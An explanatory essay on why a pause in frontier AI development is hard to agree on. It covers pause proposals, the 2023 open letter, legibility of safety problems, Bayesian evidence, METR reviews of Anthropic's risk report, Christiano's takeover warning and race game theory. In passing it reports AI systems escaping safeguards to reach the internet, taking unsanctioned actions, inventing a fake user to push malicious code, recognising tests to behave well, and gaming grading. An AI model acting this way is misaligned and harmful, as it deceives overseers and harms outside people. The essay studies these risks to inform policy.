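# Why a pause in AI development is hard to achieve without a reason others can understand and check

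## What a pause would stop, who would have to agree, and what counts as a legible reason

A pause in AI development is a halt, for a fixed or open-ended time, in building more capable AI models. A moratorium is a pause set by formal agreement or law. Proposals for either almost always concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. By September 2023, OpenAI, Meta and regulators typically used the term to distinguish the largest and potentially riskiest models from others, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023).

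To train a frontier model, developers start with a huge network of adjustable numbers, feed it text, images and computer code, and repeatedly adjust the numbers until the network predicts the material well. After this stage, called pretraining, they train the model further on particular tasks and reward good results. All this takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, data centres with enough electricity and cooling to run them for weeks or months, and researchers who know how to stop a run from going wrong. Very few organisations have all of these, so few parties would have to agree to a pause. That is one reason some people think a pause is possible. Another is that a large data centre is hard to hide.

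Stopping large training runs is a much smaller request than stopping AI research. In November 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, put off pretraining its next model until January at the earliest but continued its other research, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that a six-week delay of this sort would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thought his model's estimate was a little too low. While the large run waits, researchers keep finding better methods in smaller experiments, and the run then starts from those methods.

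### Four proposals that often go by one name

An immediate pause begins now, without waiting for further signs of danger. The best-known call for one is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023). Lifland also wants one, and would stop AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time and to show China that an offer of a deal is serious. He would resume slowly if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed set on racing.

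In a conditional pause, a company or government commits in advance to stop if a stated danger sign appears. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a very loose commitment of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that he believes people can build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Nobody outside the company could tell when that condition was met. OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) reverses the burden of proof by requiring all developers, including OpenAI's own, to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, thought this was a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Whether he is right depends on where the thresholds are set and who decides which safeguards are sufficient.

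Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Amodei argues for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take adequate time to align and safeguard them, and would let outside evaluators confirm that they had done so. (To align an AI system is to make it pursue the aims its developers intend.) He considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One pacing tool is a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to improve later models. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human input. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up throughout, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

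A ban on superintelligence would prohibit only AI that exceeds human abilities in reasoning and problem-solving. The Future of Life Institute launched a call for such a ban in October 2025. The signatories want it to last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, listed among the first to sign the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The count on the institute's site has since passed 134,000. A company could comply with this ban and still train a stronger model every few months, as long as none was superintelligent. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development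 of superintelligent AI* (2025) blurred this distinction by describing the statement as a call for "a pause".

### Who can stop what

A company needs nobody's permission to put off a training run, withhold a finished model from the public, or keep that model from its own researchers. Amodei stressed that no security incident had forced Anthropic's delay. The company will extend it if the model's safety work has not reached the standard by January, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese business report. OpenAI had already halted the training of its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet. But no company can stop a competitor. Even a friendly agreement between rivals may face legal obstacles, and Amodei expects that some forms of coordination will need government support.

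Governments can stop AI companies against their will by requiring a licence for release, forbidding a training run, or restricting chip sales. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios in 2023 that China already required chatbots to go through an approval process, which he took as proof that governments can slow releases if they want to. The US government has so far relied on promises. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing" that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) described the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead and self-policing. A government's orders mostly apply only within its borders, so a lasting pause would also need the agreement of other governments, especially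 China's.

Scientists have less formal control than governments or companies, but a training run needs their labour, and they can withhold it. Others also rely on their judgement, because a minister or company director who cannot assess a technical danger will ask what the experts think. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including several chief scientists, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, but did not offer to stop work themselves. John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This matters because researchers who each worry in private, and assume their colleagues don't, will not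 act together.

### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014, campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Its staff wrote the 2023 letter in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI charities. It is dated 22 March, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to include all the key actors and to be public and verifiable, meaning that others could check whether the parties were keeping to it. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

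The signatories' reason was that laboratories were in an out-of-control race to build digital minds that not even their makers could understand, predict or reliably control. They asked whether people should automate away all the jobs, let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, or develop nonhuman minds that might one day replace them, and whether people should risk losing control of civilisation. They thought unelected technology executives should not make these decisions.

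On 29 March, Fortune (2023) reported that the letter had more than 1,100 signatures and that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented. Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak had signed. Someone had shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready, and pranksters had added false names that its staff had to remove. By the end of that week, the staff claimed that more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed. The letter eventually passed 31,000 signatures.

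No laboratory announced a pause. Six months later, Gizmodo (2023) described the letter as "more like a firing gun". It reported that OpenAI had pressed on with newer models, Meta had moved resources into AI, and in September Amazon had announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Max Tegmark, the physicist who led the effort, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies, whose executives he saw as locked in a "race to the bottom".

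Governments responded more than the laboratories did. The European Union strengthened its draft AI law, the US Congress held hearings, and Britain called a summit on frontier AI. The White House brought technology executives together to make voluntary safety commitments, which Aguirre dismissed as "not nearly up to the task". It is hard to know how much the letter contributed, since ChatGPT had drawn public attention to AI a few months earlier and legislators had their own reasons to act. Signatories disagreed about what the letter had achieved. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), Bengio praised governments for being open to dialogue, while the psychologist Gary Marcus complained of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of Inflection AI, thought the signatories had been "virtue signaling"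 and had lost credibility with the developers whose help they needed.

### Four questions, and how the letter answered them

A legible reason is one that people outside the field can understand, check and repeat to others. For a pause, anyone who offers such a reason has to answer four questions:

- What is the danger?
- Why stop now?
- What is the time for?
- When does the stop end?

An outsider needs to know how a model would lead to harm, in enough detail to look for evidence. Unless it is clear when the pause should start, everybody can agree in principle and carry on for another year. The time has to be used for something that the pause makes possible and that somebody will actually do. A company is also unlikely to stop, and a government is unlikely to defend the cost of stopping, if they can't tell whether the pause will last six months or forever.

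The 2023 letter's demand for a six-month pause on models stronger than GPT-4 was easy to repeat. The reason for it was harder to repeat, because the signatories named several dangers that do not all call for the same remedy. Machines could already write propaganda in 2023, and a halt to larger models would not have stopped them. Loss of control did bear on larger models, but the letter did not explain how it would happen and only cited books and technical papers. A few days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) gave some concrete cases. Researchers had shown that a model for finding medicines could generate biochemical weapons instead, and GPT-4 had tricked a gig worker into solving a test meant to keep bots out. A newspaper reader can follow both cases, but they concern systems that already existed. The institute also conceded that even the scientists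 who work on AI every day were divided over the prospect of human-level AI.

To explain why the laboratories should stop in March 2023, the signatories observed that AI systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. They also quoted OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied, "We agree. That point is now." This is good rhetoric, but the signatories gave no test result or measured threshold to show why GPT-4 was the place to stop.

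The signatories were clearest about how to use the time. Laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would enforce them. Policymakers would set up regulators, track large pools of computing power, decide who is liable for harm that AI causes, and fund safety research. Amodei has since objected that the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from them. His objection applies to the technical half of the plan, since a legislature can draft a liability rule even when models are weak.

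The pause had no firm end date. The letter called for "at least" six months, and the institute admitted within days that the work would "undoubtedly take longer". Nor did it define what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. It suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy, with a limit at "some threshold", but gave no figure. The protocols were supposed to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but nobody was given the job of deciding when they did. The 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence sets conditions for lifting the ban but no date, and it also doesn't name anyone to decide when the conditions are met.

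Better answers might not have changed the outcome. The institute believed that the laboratories would have liked a pause but kept going because of competition. If so, they already had a reason to pause and lacked assurance that the others would pause too. We cannot tell from the six months of 2023 whether the reason or the assurance was missing, because the letter included neither a clear threshold nor a way to check compliance.

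The political feasibility of a policy is how likely governments and companies are to adopt it and keep to it if people seriously push for it. This likelihood changes with events, so a policy that had no chance one year may have a fair chance three years later.

### From the 2023 letter to December 2026

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its call for a six-month pause.
- 22 September 2023: The six months run out without a pause.
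- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosts a summit on the safety of frontier AI at Bletchley Park.
- 2024: UN member states agree the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, which UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* lists as the mandate for a model of AI governance.
- September 2025: Hinton and others call for an international agreement on AI "red lines" by the end of 2026, as Semafor reported.
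- 22 October 2025: More than 800 public figures call for a ban on superintelligence.
- 28 July 2026: Employees of frontier companies ask Washington for tools to pace AI, with 1,134 signatures on the day, by the count in Stan (2026), *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.
- 12–13 September 2026: Amodei publishes his first essay on pacing, prompted in part by the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked outside systems; Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted favourable responses from Musk and from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.
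- September 2026: OpenAI halts training of its most powerful models for a time.
- 26 September 2026: China and the United States announce a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic discloses its training delay, and OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence.
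- 1 December 2026: Lifland replies that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible.

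## How a danger becomes understandable to the people who must act on it

Company directors and ministers who can stop an AI project have rarely studied AI safety, so they act on the problems that other people have managed to explain. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, argued in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that this can make good safety research dangerous. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see or understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to grasp or in a common blind spot. He acknowledges that legibility is a matter of degree and uses two categories for brevity.

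### How solving a problem can shorten the time left

Wei Dai argues that leaders are unlikely to release an AI while they can see an unsolved problem with it, but that problems they cannot see will not stop them. Each visible problem that researchers solve therefore removes a reason to delay release. Suppose that researchers will solve the last visible problem in 2028 and the last hidden one in 2032. The company releases its AI in 2028, four years too early. If extra staff help solve the visible problems by 2027, the company releases it five years too early. Wei Dai concluded that, for anyone chiefly worried about human extinction and similar catastrophes, work on highly visible problems has low or even negative expected value, much like work on making AI more capable.

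Once leaders understand a hidden problem, they hold the AI back until somebody solves it, so Wei Dai rates a successful explanation as almost as good as a solution. He ranks explaining the problem above working on it directly, because a company is unlikely to build in the fix for a problem it does not recognise. In the discussion below the essay, he pointed out an awkward consequence, which is that a researcher who spends years on an obscure problem and finally convinces everyone it is real should then move to another one, if others are still obscure.

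Wei Dai had the idea while trying to work out why he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Dai had repeatedly said he wanted more philosophers in the field.

*Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), a list written after readers asked for examples, includes two dangers that nobody can demonstrate to company directors. One is that human morality often grows out of contests for status, which amplify random parts of what people value. An AI that faithfully served such a morality could do terrible things with everyone's approval. The other is that the power AI gives people may corrupt their values, or reveal what those values were all along. By contrast, directors can watch a jailbreak, in which a user talks a chatbot into breaking its rules, and then watch it fail after a fix.

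Wei Dai thinks AI could go wrong in many separate ways, and that short pauses may therefore achieve surprisingly little compared with long ones. If there are ten problems, any one of which could cause a disaster, and a six-month pause gives researchers time to solve three, the other seven could still cause one. This counts against the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter, and is unwelcome news for a legislator who wants to know what six months would achieve.

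He doubted that even the greatest plausible effort could make all of these problems clear to the people who matter. He thought it might work better to persuade leaders that there are probably important problems they cannot see, so it is very risky to decide based only on the visible ones. This may well be true, but a minister can't do much with it, because it comes with no test or date and people could say the same of any new technology.

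### Whether leaders would stop if they saw the danger

One commenter on the essay doubted its premise, calling it "the halt assumption". The commenter noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Another reader expected competitive pressure to lead companies to deploy even an AI that plainly had a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. On this view, leaders may understand the danger and still tolerate a great deal of risk. If so, Wei Dai's case against work on visible problems also fails, because solving them cannot speed up a release that nobody was delaying.

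Events in 2026, including OpenAI's training halt in September, gave some support to the idea that companies will slow down for a problem they can see, at least for a few weeks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, after a wave of incidents in which models pursued aims their developers had not intended. No leading company has yet held back for years at great cost, which a hard problem might require even if it is visible.

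Another reader distrusted any argument of this form, which tells people not to do something plainly good because others may respond badly. The standard reply to such arguments is that "good things are good". Wei Dai answered that people who make AI more capable could use the same defense, since a capable AI does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. The reader thought capabilities research was different because it directly builds the dangerous thing. That difference is real but smaller than it seems, because a theoretical advance can make AI more capable without anyone building anything.

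Wei Dai also addressed an older counterargument from Paul Christiano, who developed a method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. Christiano argued that researchers can need to solve visible problems before they can solve hidden ones. For example, aligning today's models teaches them skills they will need to align models too capable for people to check. Wei Dai replied that there may be even more obscure problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

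Wei Dai claimed that it is valuable to turn an obscure problem into a visible one. One reader objected that people may well solve an alignment problem once they can see it, and that any advance in alignment has implications for capabilities. Another reader questioned whether explaining a problem is separate from solving it. If problems become visible gradually, trying to solve a partly visible one is a good way to make it clearer. For instance, trying to stop a model from cheating on its tests produces examples of cheating that a director will look at.

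The most awkward reply to Wei Dai came from a reader who suggested that obscure problems may be obscure because they don't matter. The longer a problem goes without anyone explaining how it would lead to catastrophe, the reader argued, the less likely it is to do so. The reader asked for one example of a problem that had once seemed esoteric and later acquired a clear and compelling story. A good candidate is a machine that notices it is being tested and behaves well until the test is over, which writers on AI risk long discussed as a thought experiment. In November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that AI systems can now recognise when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). One example does not show how many of the other problems on Wei Dai's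 list will acquire such a story.

### How far one finding should move different people

Even a leader who would stop at some level of risk needs evidence to believe that the risk has reached that level. Bayes' rule gives how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The new odds that the belief is true are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the belief is true, divided by its probability if the belief is false.

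Suppose researchers catch a model deceiving them, and everyone agrees that this is five times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. A sceptic starts at 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99. The finding raises those odds to 5 to 99, or about 5%. A worried expert starts at 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7. The same finding raises those odds to 15 to 7, or about 68%.

| Belief before | After evidence 5 times likelier if the danger is real | After evidence 25 times likelier |
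|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% | 20.2% |
| 5% | 20.8% | 56.8% |
| 30% | 68.2% | 91.5% |

If both think action should start when the probability of danger reaches 20%, only the expert acts. To reach that threshold, the sceptic would need evidence about 25 times as likely if the danger is real than if it is not. Neither has made a mistake, but the matter now looks close to settled to the expert, while the sceptic has heard a great deal of alarm about evidence that raised their estimate by four percentage points.

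The expert was already above 20% before the finding, so it changed the expert's confidence but not the decision. It changes the decision only for people who started between about 5% and 20%. Two findings of this strength would be just enough to bring the sceptic above 20%, provided that they are independent, and ten newspaper articles about one incident count as only one finding.

Whether a 20% risk justifies a pause depends on how the harm of pausing compares with the harm of the disaster. A pause that would prevent the disaster is worthwhile when the probability of the disaster, multiplied by its harm, exceeds the harm of pausing. Someone who thinks a pause would do a fifth as much harm as the disaster should therefore act when the risk exceeds 20%. Someone who is thinking of extinction will rate the disaster's harm far higher and may act at 1% or less. But if rivals would carry on, one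 company's pause might remove only a tenth of the risk. If that pause still did a fifth as much harm as the disaster, it would not be justified even if disaster were otherwise certain. A director in that position can be shown clearly that the risk is 20% and still deploy, as Wei Dai's critic predicted.

In real cases, people also disagree about the figure of five. An expert who has read thousands of transcripts has some idea how often a harmless model does something that looks like deception, but a newspaper reader has to take the expert's word for it.

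### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

Company reports are meant to supply evidence that others can check. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* rated as low the risk that its models, as of mid-July, would cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. In February, Anthropic had rated this risk very low. The report is 186 pages long, and its argument about this risk rests on eight main claims. One is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", meaning that Anthropic probably hasn't missed bad aims that affect everything the models do. Another is that if such misalignment does exist, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic admitted that its models might recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they grow.

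METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess, like Anthropic's, was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

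People can quote this review accurately and still draw opposite messages from it. A company spokesman can say that independent evaluators agree the risk is low, and a campaigner can say that the same evaluators found the evidence far from adequate. Why the evaluators agree matters more than either quotation. If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, the low-risk finding will stop holding as they get stronger, and Anthropic and METR can't say exactly when.

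An outsider also has to judge how far to trust the reviewers. Jurkovic and colleagues described their work as relatively lightweight and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

METR had much better access for its next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid giving other developers information that could speed them up. The reason is sensible, but the redactions leave the public unable to check the conclusions. Even the people who saw the redacted evidence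 found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold is supposed to give outsiders something simple to watch for, yet specialists could not say with confidence whether the models had crossed this one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested publicly available models, also found that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

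Good behaviour in a test is even harder to interpret. In a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is due to improved training or to the newer models recognising a test. If a well-trained model and a model that recognises the test would both behave well, good behaviour is about equally likely either way. The multiplier in Bayes' rule is then close to one, so the result should not change anyone's mind much.

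Cotra thinks the science does not yet support the way people talk about auditing and verifying safety. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims that an auditor could disprove. They publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. She wants companies to publish the evidence itself, because nobody can build safety standards on private judgement.

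### Christiano's warning

METR's reviews can leave a reader unsure how worried to be, but Christiano made his level of concern clear. He opened the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He means that AI systems with their own goals would be in control, as humans are now, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. *Driverless*, a journalist's account of the lectures (Wells, 2026), begins, "It's hard to believe I'm writing this."

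Christiano's opinion carries weight because he led alignment research at OpenAI, later ran AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and had just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. He also gave reasons, arguing that training rewards a model for getting a high score rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. His main example, reported in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), came from the UK institute's tests. An agent posted malicious code to a public software project, then invented a fake user to persuade the human maintainer that the code was reasonable.

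Outsiders can check that example but not the step from it to a probability, because there are no past takeovers to count and Christiano's numbers are judgements that depend on many things he knows and they don't. The numbers also need to be quoted carefully. He put the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Over three years he put it near 50% if the companies take no proactive steps, a condition missing from the headline of EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). In an interview published the same month (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. That estimate is for the capability existing, whereas the 10% is for a takeover happening.

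How far a warning should move a sceptic depends on the sceptic's opinion of the person giving it. Suppose the sceptic from the earlier example, who puts the danger at 1%, believes that Christiano would be 90% likely to give the warning if the danger were real and 60% likely if it were not, because worried people tend to stay worried. The warning is then 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, and the sceptic's estimate should rise from 1% to 1.5%. If another sceptic also starts at 1% but thinks Christiano would be only 5% likely to warn of a false danger, the ratio is 18 and the estimate should rise to about 15%. The estimates differ only because the sceptics judge Christiano differently, and neither sceptic has learned anything about AI models. Warnings are even harder to interpret when experts revise their figures. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction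 to the extinction risk for newcomers, quotes Geoffrey Hinton as calling a 10% chance within 20 years reasonable and also as putting the risk above 50%, so a newspaper could accurately print either figure.

Christiano's recommendation is easier to assess than his probabilities. He wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can secure their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligent system while it was still improving, and the American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw it going wrong. A minister can understand the risk of theft without knowing anything about alignment. Security experts could also check whether the companies had met the condition for resuming, though they would have to agree on how much security is enough.

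He also warned that the danger may become harder to understand as it grows. An AI system that was resisting a government could recruit human allies and spread confusion about what was happening. Ordinary people would not know whether an AI was out of control or a government or company was abusing its power. Anyone waiting for the danger to become unmistakable before acting is assuming that this confusion won't occur.

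### The view that people understand the case and reject it

Some people who oppose a pause know the argument for it and think it is wrong, though Wei Dai's argument can leave the impression that they have missed something. One example is the Internet Governance Project, a group at Georgia Tech that studies internet policy. In a 2026 essay, it responded to Anthropic, which had written in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI because recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control. The essay quotes this reasoning at length before rejecting it.

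Some critics deny that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI system, and point out that Anthropic itself calls recursive self-improvement "not inevitable". Anthropic also said that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. For the outcome these critics deny to happen, AI would have to become able to improve its successors, and the improvements would have to keep adding up without stalling for lack of chips or experiments. The resulting system would then have to pursue aims of its own and prevail over the people who control its electricity. A critic can accept the first of these steps and reject the last. METR's work on automated research mainly concerns the first. So far, only arguments support the last, such as Christiano's that humans would have little chance against a sufficiently capable system even if its developers had trained it entirely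 inside a data centre.

The group also observes that humans are still around three years after the 2023 letter. This is weak evidence that the signatories were wrong, because they feared models much stronger than GPT-4, and people would still have been alive in 2026 even if those fears were correct. It does count against anyone who predicted a catastrophe by now. The group also cites US unemployment of 4.3%, which counts against predictions that AI would abolish all jobs but doesn't address Anthropic's June argument, which was about control.

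Its remaining objection is that governments would not trust one another enough to pause and could not force a powerful state to comply. Someone who believed everything Christiano said in Toronto could still agree with that. "The case for a pause" therefore covers two claims, that the danger is serious and that a pause would reduce it. Surveys or debates that ask only about the pause will mix up people who doubt the danger with people who doubt that a pause would help.

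Researchers could find out how much of the resistance comes from misunderstanding by asking critics to restate the case in words its supporters accept, and then to say which step they reject. Bensinger and colleagues provide suitable steps: AI ability does not stop at the human level, superintelligent AI would very likely pursue goals, the goals would very likely be wrong, and building such an AI would be lethal. If misunderstanding is the obstacle, critics who can restate the case should be more worried than those who can't, and a good explanation should make the second group more worried. If the case is unconvincing, critics who can restate it will not change their minds and will tend to reject the same step.

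It would also help to ask people in advance what finding would change their minds. A sceptic who names one, sees it confirmed and then asks for another has not been weighing evidence. Worried experts should also have to name a result that would reassure them.

Specialists who know the case for AI risk thoroughly disagree about parts of it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) wrote for colleagues at Anthropic that most current models were pretty well aligned but that he remained very worried about future ones. A later post on the same forum is titled *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. People this close to the subject are unlikely to disagree because they misunderstand it. A legislator who has heard of AI risk only from headlines is much more likely to misunderstand it, so whether misunderstanding is the obstacle probably depends on the audience. A director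 who can restate the case, puts the danger at 30% and still orders the next training run does not need a better explanation.

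## Why companies do not stop alone, and what a shared reason changes

A director who takes the danger seriously may still order the next training run because a rival will carry on. A simple model with two companies helps show when that is a good reason. Its numbers are assumed for illustration, and different numbers would change when the reason holds.

Each company either races or pauses. The chance of a catastrophe is q if only one races and 2q if both do. In a catastrophe, each company loses 100, whichever of them caused it. Leaving that loss aside, each gets 4 if both pause and 6 if both race. If only one races, it gets 10 for pulling ahead, and the other gets −5 for falling behind. The payoffs in the table are these amounts minus the expected loss, with q as a fraction, so 1% is 0.01.

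| Situation | Before any catastrophe | Expected loss | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both race | 6 | 200q | 6 − 200q |
| Racing while the rival pauses | 10 | 100q | 10 − 100q |
| Pausing while the rival races | −5 | 100q | −5 − 100q |

A joint pause is better than a joint race when q is above 1%, because 6 − 200q is then less than 4. A company whose rival has paused should pause too when q is above 6%, because 10 − 100q is then less than 4. A company whose rival is racing should still pause when q is above 11%, because 6 − 200q is then less than −5 − 100q.

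Below 1%, racing is best for both companies together. From 1% to 6%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both paused. From 6% to 11%, they are in an assurance game, in which each wants to pause if and only if it expects the other to. Above 11%, each company does best by pausing even if the other races.

At q = 2%, the payoffs are:

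| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A 4, B 4 | A −7, B 8 |
| **A races** | A 8, B −7 | A 2, B 2 |

Each company in the table gets more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by pausing. Promises to pause don't help, because each company would gain by breaking its own. But a fine of more than 4 for racing would make pausing the better choice when the rival pauses, and a fine of more than 9 would make it the better choice whatever the rival did.

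At q = 10%, they are:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A 4, B 4 | A −15, B 0 |
| **A races** | A 0, B −15 | A −14, B −14 |

Now neither company wants to race if its rival has paused, since racing yields 0 and pausing yields 4. But a company that expects its rival to race will race too, because racing yields −14 and pausing alone yields −15. If evidence moves both companies' estimates from 2% to 10%, they no longer need anyone to punish cheating, but each still needs a good reason to expect the other to stop.

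*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a similar table to present the race as its supporters see it, as a prisoner's dilemma, and warns readers not to rely much on the numbers beyond their order. The paper then disputes that order, arguing that racing increases several risks and that its supporters may overestimate the benefits of winning.

The two-company model also assumes that each racer adds to the danger. If a single uncontrolled system is enough to ruin everybody, one racer creates all of the danger and a second adds none. A company whose rival is racing then faces the same expected loss whether it pauses or not, and racing is better by 11 however large the danger. In the more elaborate model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals also race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". Explaining the danger better cannot persuade a company to stop alone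 if stopping alone does not reduce the danger.

### Why each company must know what the other believes

Suppose company A knows the danger is 10%, but company B privately believes it is 2%. B will race whatever A does. If A realises this, A will race too, so one company's doubt is enough to make both race.

Even if both companies believe the danger is 10%, A may still race if it suspects that B believes it is only 2%. Let p be the chance, in A's estimate, that B will pause. A's expected payoff is 4p − 15(1 − p) from pausing and −14(1 − p) from racing. These are equal when p is 20%, so A should pause if it thinks B is at least 20% likely to do so. A company needs less trust in its rival as the danger grows. For a danger of q within the assurance range, the required chance is (11 − 100q)/5, which is 80% when q is 7% and 40% when q is 9%.

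Company B is making the same calculation about company A, and each has to guess what the other is guessing. A memo from A's safety team can change what A believes about the danger, but A learns nothing about B from it. A demonstration that both boards watch together is more useful, because each board sees the other watching. This is why common knowledge matters to a pause, and why a reason that only specialists can follow is of limited use even if it has convinced specialists at every company.

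Common knowledge of the danger is not enough if each company is sure that the other will race anyway. One way out is for a company to stop first, publicly. If it puts the danger at 10%, a rival that shares the estimate will follow, since following is worth 4 to the rival and racing on is worth 0. If the first company isn't sure that its rival shares the estimate, stopping is still better than a joint race as long as the chance that the rival follows is more than 1/19 (about 5%). If the first company's estimate were 2%, that chance would have to be 82%, and a rival that also believed 2% would not follow.

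### When information makes a race worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, seems to reach the opposite conclusion about information. In its model, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the chance that it avoids a disaster, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

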